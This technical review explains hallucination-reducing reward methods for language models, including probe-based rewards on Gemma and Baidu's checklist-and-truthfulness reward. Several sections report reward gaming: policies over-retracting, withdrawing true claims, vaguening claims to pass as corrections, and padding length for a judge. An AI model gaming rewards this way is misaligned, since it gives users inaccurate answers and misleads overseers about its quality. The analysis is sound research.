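A biography of an obscure person may contain many made-up claims that no web page contradicts. The binary reward lets a claim pass, whether true or false, when the evidence is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people check a set of claims, and the evidence was inconclusive for many of them.

Let d be the chance that the documents and the verifier expose a false claim. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability

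1 − (1 − p)d

Suppose each of the policy's claims about a small-town mayor is 20% likely to be true, and let d be the chance that the checker catches a false claim. If d is 0.5, a biography with ten such claims passes 0.6% of the time. If d is 0.05, it passes 66% of the time, even though about eight of the claims are false.

If the documents reveal no errors, d is 0 and every answer about the mayor earns 1. Every answer then scores the group average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The reward neither encourages the inventions, as an overestimating reward model would, nor discourages them. Any caution about the mayor would have to carry over from training on people with more web coverage. This is especially important because the developers dropped training prompts with fewer than three reliable documents.

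Some caution probably carries over, given how many false claims disappeared from the test biographies. But the published results do not separate famous people from obscure ones, so it is unclear whether the policy stops inventing details about people whom the web hardly mentions. One could test this by grouping the test biographies by the number of available documents and counting the claims in each group that no document supports or contradicts.

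Giving 0 for unsupported claims, as Wang and colleagues did, would close the loophole, but it would also penalise true facts that the documents omit. It may not produce reliable biographies either. When their models wrote biographies from memory, training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims by about half for Qwen and by more for Llama. Yet the share of biographies with no unsupported sentence fell from about 10% to below 1% for Qwen. For Llama, it rose from zero to between 4% and 9%, depending on the judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the low shares to the models' limited knowledge of the people, which their training did not address.

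## Rewards drawn from what the model itself knows

If no web page mentions a small-town mayor, a search cannot show which claims about her are invented. The policy's internal activity may still help identify them, because it can differ between recalling a fact that appeared often in the training text and making one up. Two recent methods base a reward on such differences. Both check a large set of claims against outside sources once, before reinforcement learning begins, and then train without searches. The claims come from the policy's starting model, as in the recipe for a conservative reward model.

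### Probes that look for false claims

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a claim is false. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

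To get labelled examples for the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 factual questions four times each. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted around 65 claims per answer and checked them by web search. It found 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers then showed Gemma the 1.14 million unsupported claims, described each as a possible mistake by a student, and asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini graded the results and accepted 69.4% of the retractions but only 14.7% of the corrections, so Gemma was much better at withdrawing a false claim than at replacing it with a true one.

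Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a factual question.
2. One probe finds the claims in the answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. A score of at least 0.7 flags the claim.
3. In a separate context, the policy writes 32 responses to the flagged claim, each of which keeps, retracts or corrects it.
4. The frozen starting model processes each response, and a probe on its activations scores the fix. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.

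The reward for a fix is

legibility × substance × probe score

The starting model gives a written judgement of whether each response is legible and has substance. A response has substance if it states specifically what was wrong, so a vague "I may have made a mistake" gets a reward of 0 regardless of its probe score. An unreadable response gets a small negative reward.

Because retractions are easier to write than corrections, their probe score is multiplied by 0.65. A retraction that scores 0.9 therefore earns 0.585, and a correction earns more only if it scores above 0.585. This comparison makes sense only if the scores behave like probabilities, so Prasad and colleagues checked that their probes were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases scored at 0.7 were positive. On held-out answers, the probe for false claims scored a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the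 time.

A calibrated probe's scores are right only on average, though. Even if only 5% of the corrections it scores at 0.95 are wrong, a policy that learns to write more corrections like those wrong ones will make the scores too high on average.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the policy on 999 questions, a quarter of them about people, and report 58% fewer false claims than the starting model made. This result is for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. Each response keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. The system picks the most common of these choices and uses the highest-scoring response of that type.

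| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy writing by itself | 15.8 | 10 |
| Fixes placed in the text during writing | 9.6 | 35 |
| After crediting the successful fixes | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the policy writes without help. That change is a side effect, since the reward applied to the fixes, not the original answers. The 35 points arise because the policy continues writing after each fix and is then less likely to build on the error and more cautious in general. The last row counts a false claim as removed once the policy has retracted or corrected it, although the reader still sees the claim, followed by something like "actually, let me check that".

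Much of this benefit does not require reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, placing the untrained model's fixes in the text prevents about a quarter of the false claims. With the successful fixes included, the untrained model and the probes together reduce false claims by about 31%. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded fixes raises that reduction to 39.4%, but the fine-tuned model makes as many false claims as before when it writes by itself. Reinforcement learning with a single response per flagged claim achieves a reduction of about 57%, so writing 32 responses adds little.

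The remaining errors are mostly ones the probes missed or the policy failed to repair. With fixes in the text, the probes detected 56% of the false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, leaving 42% badly handled.

### What it costs

Scoring fixes with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000 in search fees alone over the first 300 training steps. The probes cost about $3,800 in computing time, 90 times less, but this leaves out the labels they were trained on. Grading roughly 660,000 fixes at the same search price would add about $23,000, making the probes about 13 times cheaper on a first run. Later runs can reuse the probes.

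### Signs of over-optimisation

The policy achieved its results while saying about as much as the starting model. Without fixes in the text, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6. Gemini preferred the policy's answers 50.9% of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Padding could not help much, because a true sentence about something else does not repair the flagged claim. Probes can lose accuracy when researchers train a model against them, but these still selected equally good fixes at the end of the run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change this.

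Early in training, the policy favoured retracting false claims, which is easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught but corrected fewer than 3%, down from 4% before training. The researchers had anticipated this and added a penalty on retractions that rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the fixes. By step 360, the policy corrected 17% and retracted 36%. The combined success rate was about the same as at step 60, so later training mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

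A more lasting problem is that the probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. Before training, Gemma left about 38% of these claims alone, but the trained policy almost never did. Keeping a claim earns a reward of 0, while any readable and specific fix earns something, even at the lowest possible probe score, so the policy has no incentive to defend a true claim. In one published example, an answer named two historical makers of surgical instruments, one apparently invented and one real, and the policy denied that either had been prominent. In another, the policy was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, when it said it had never heard of the case and then kept retracting its own statements. Such derailments occurred in about 3% of answers. The 58% figure already subtracts the damage to wrongly flagged claims.

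A fix can also succeed by making the claim vaguer. One answer illustrated severe bleeding with an invented crash at a specific motorway exit and date. The policy replaced it with "severe blood loss from internal bleeding or dehydration", which Gemini accepted as a correction.

### The same model asked in words

Probes on Gemma's activations picked better responses than Gemma's own ratings did. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write up to 256 responses to each flagged claim, then picked one using either the probes or Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. With one response, Gemma handled about 17% of the false claims properly. Choosing among 256 raised this to 34% with the probes but only 22% with the ratings.

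In an earlier version of the project, they also used such ratings as the training reward, and the policy became less accurate. They attribute this to the ratings, which were poor at distinguishing good fixes from bad ones. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the run with the final method, so this is a single result from a different set-up. It is still a clear case of over-optimisation in which the same model supplied both the answers and the reward.

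There are several possible reasons why a model would state something that its own activations indicate is doubtful. Goodfire suggests that many tasks, such as writing fiction, call for invention, and that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The parts of the network that check facts may also have little influence on the parts that generate text. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

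### A checklist of what the base model can say

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, grades the whole answer rather than repairs to it, as probes do. It rewards both avoiding errors and including facts that the base model can state.

For each of about 13,000 training questions, the base model Qwen2.5-14B writes eight answers. Another model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of about 11 facts. Every fact comes from the base model's own answers, so the checklist contains only facts the base model can produce. It could be long for Marie Curie but include only the party and town of an obscure mayor.

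The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness reward model. It starts from the same base model and estimates from memory whether a claim is true. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it was right 83.5% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, a small verifier counts how many checklist facts the answer states correctly (A), contradicts (B) or omits (M). The reward combines three scores:

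recall = A ÷ (A + B + M)

checklist precision = A ÷ (A + B)

truthfulness = average score from the truthfulness reward model over all claims

In the main version, recall and checklist precision each have a weight of ¼, and truthfulness has ½. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length and incorrect formatting. None of these terms needs a search. A training step takes 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 for a FActScore reward, but the method first needs about 20 hours of one-time preparation.

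Suppose a 20-claim biography of Curie states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8. The three main terms of the reward add up to 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.76. Padding the biography with a true sentence about Warsaw that scores 0.98 but is not on the checklist still raises the reward by 0.004. Adding a missing checklist fact with the same score raises it by 0.034, about eight times as much.

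### Accuracy and detail pull apart

The results below are for policies trained directly from Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and its detail score is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the base model's on LongFact, another test.

| Reward | Biographies: precision | LongWiki: precision | LongWiki: detail | Win rate |
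|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with ten examples) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 0.661 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 0.532 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate biographies, but it cut detail on LongWiki by almost half, and the judge usually preferred the untrained model. The checklist alone gave good coverage but hardly any gain in accuracy. Combining the two kept the detail but was somewhat less accurate than using the truthfulness reward alone.

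The high win rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4.1 had instructions to value comprehensiveness and the policy's outputs grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training. The advantage over a FActScore reward is also inconsistent. When training started from a version of the model already trained on a reasoning model's outputs, the FActScore reward reached 57.6% on biographies and the combined reward reached 55.7%, although the combined reward preserved much more detail.

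Scores on biographies also rose for smaller and larger base models, and for an instruction-tuned version, which went from 61.1% to 65.0%. In one example, the instruction-tuned model gave the wrong birthday, Oxford college and American law school for the lawyer Amal Clooney before training, and the right ones afterwards. Its network evidently contained the facts already, although a single pair of answers could differ by chance.

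As in the conservative reward model experiment, the evaluation of biographies is not fully independent of the training. The same 72-billion-parameter verifier, using the same copy of Wikipedia, labelled the reward model's training claims and scored the finished biographies.

### Claims that Wikipedia cannot settle

Of the roughly 693,000 claims checked for the 14B model, Wikipedia supported 80% and refuted 4%. It did not settle the remaining 17%, and the truthfulness reward model learned nothing from them. This gap matters because those claims probably include many inventions about obscure people.

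The researchers also adjusted the training data so that true claims outnumbered false ones by two to one. If this ratio held for claims the base model could not assess, the fallback guess would be a 67% chance that each is true. The actual fallback guess could be higher or lower, since the paper does not report scores for unfamiliar claims separately.

During training, the average truthfulness score rose from 0.85 to 0.95. Measured precision rose by 14 points on biographies and 12 on LongWiki, but only 2 on LongFact, where it reached 70.4%. The gap between 95% and 70% suggests that the scores overestimate how many claims a web or Wikipedia check would support. It doesn't measure the overestimate directly, because the training and test questions differ and the evaluation counts unsettled claims as errors.

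### When the model is confidently wrong

A reward based on a model's knowledge can also reward its mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. If many web pages in the training text repeat a false story about a politician, a reward model trained from the same base model may score the story as true.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.7. Adding a false claim that scores 0.3 lowers the average to 0.66, so training discourages it. Adding a false claim that scores 0.95 raises the average to 0.72, so training encourages it. The policy learns to drop errors in which its base model has low confidence and keep those in which the base model has high confidence. Probes cause a different harm, because a false correction can earn a high reward if the probe accepts it, while a confident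 error goes unflagged and earns nothing.

The outside labels are a partial defence. A probe or reward model trained on them can learn that certain kinds of confident claims are often false, which it could not learn from the model's own confidence. In the Baidu experiments, a method that relied on the base model's estimate of whether its claims were true reached 52.0% on biographies, and its answers beat the base model's only 8.6% of the time on LongFact. But labels from a fixed set of questions cannot correct every false belief in answers to new ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its reward could reinforce the base model's mistakes.

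How often models are confidently wrong depends on the test. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on short factual questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then looked for wrong answers to the same questions under a different prompt. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. In an earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of one Mistral model's errors in one setting counted as certain, but the threshold was a probability of only 0.5.

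These are in some ways the easier cases, because the right answer is present in the model. By adjusting the model's activations, Simhi and colleagues reduced such errors by up to 22%, but they reduced errors caused by missing knowledge by less than 8%. A probe trained on outside labels might likewise find a trace of the right answer. If the model has learned only the false version, there may be no trace to find, and the range of 9% to 43% does not include these errors.

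Gemma's behaviour gives a rough figure for longer text. When Prasad and colleagues asked it to reconsider its unsupported claims, it kept 39.5% of them, although it was told to keep only those it was confident about. If Gemma's activations contain doubts that it does not express in words, this figure is an upper estimate of the share that the probes miss. The share of false claims that the probes caught also fell from 62% before training to 56% afterwards, with fixes in the text. Training would have this effect if it first removed the errors that the model had doubts about, but a six-point change could have other causes.

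FAITH, the method whose biographies shrank to a few words in an independent rerun, also bases its reward on an estimate of what the model knows. It estimates this from how consistent the model's repeated answers are, and it rewards honest refusals. Amatya and colleagues found that their version never declined any of 1,000 difficult short questions and answered only 4.9% correctly. Before this training, the model had declined 81.2%. The rerun omitted one stage of the method, and the training targets were short answers, so it does not isolate the effect of confident errors. It does show that including the model's knowledge in the reward does not guarantee caution. The rerun did not cover the Goodfire or Baidu methods.

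Prasad and colleagues propose sending claims to a stronger verifier whenever a probe is unsure. This would save money but miss the errors the probe makes confidently. Checking a random sample would catch some of them. At the search price given above, having Gemini grade 1% of the fixes would cost about $3,400 over 300 steps, slightly less than the probes cost.
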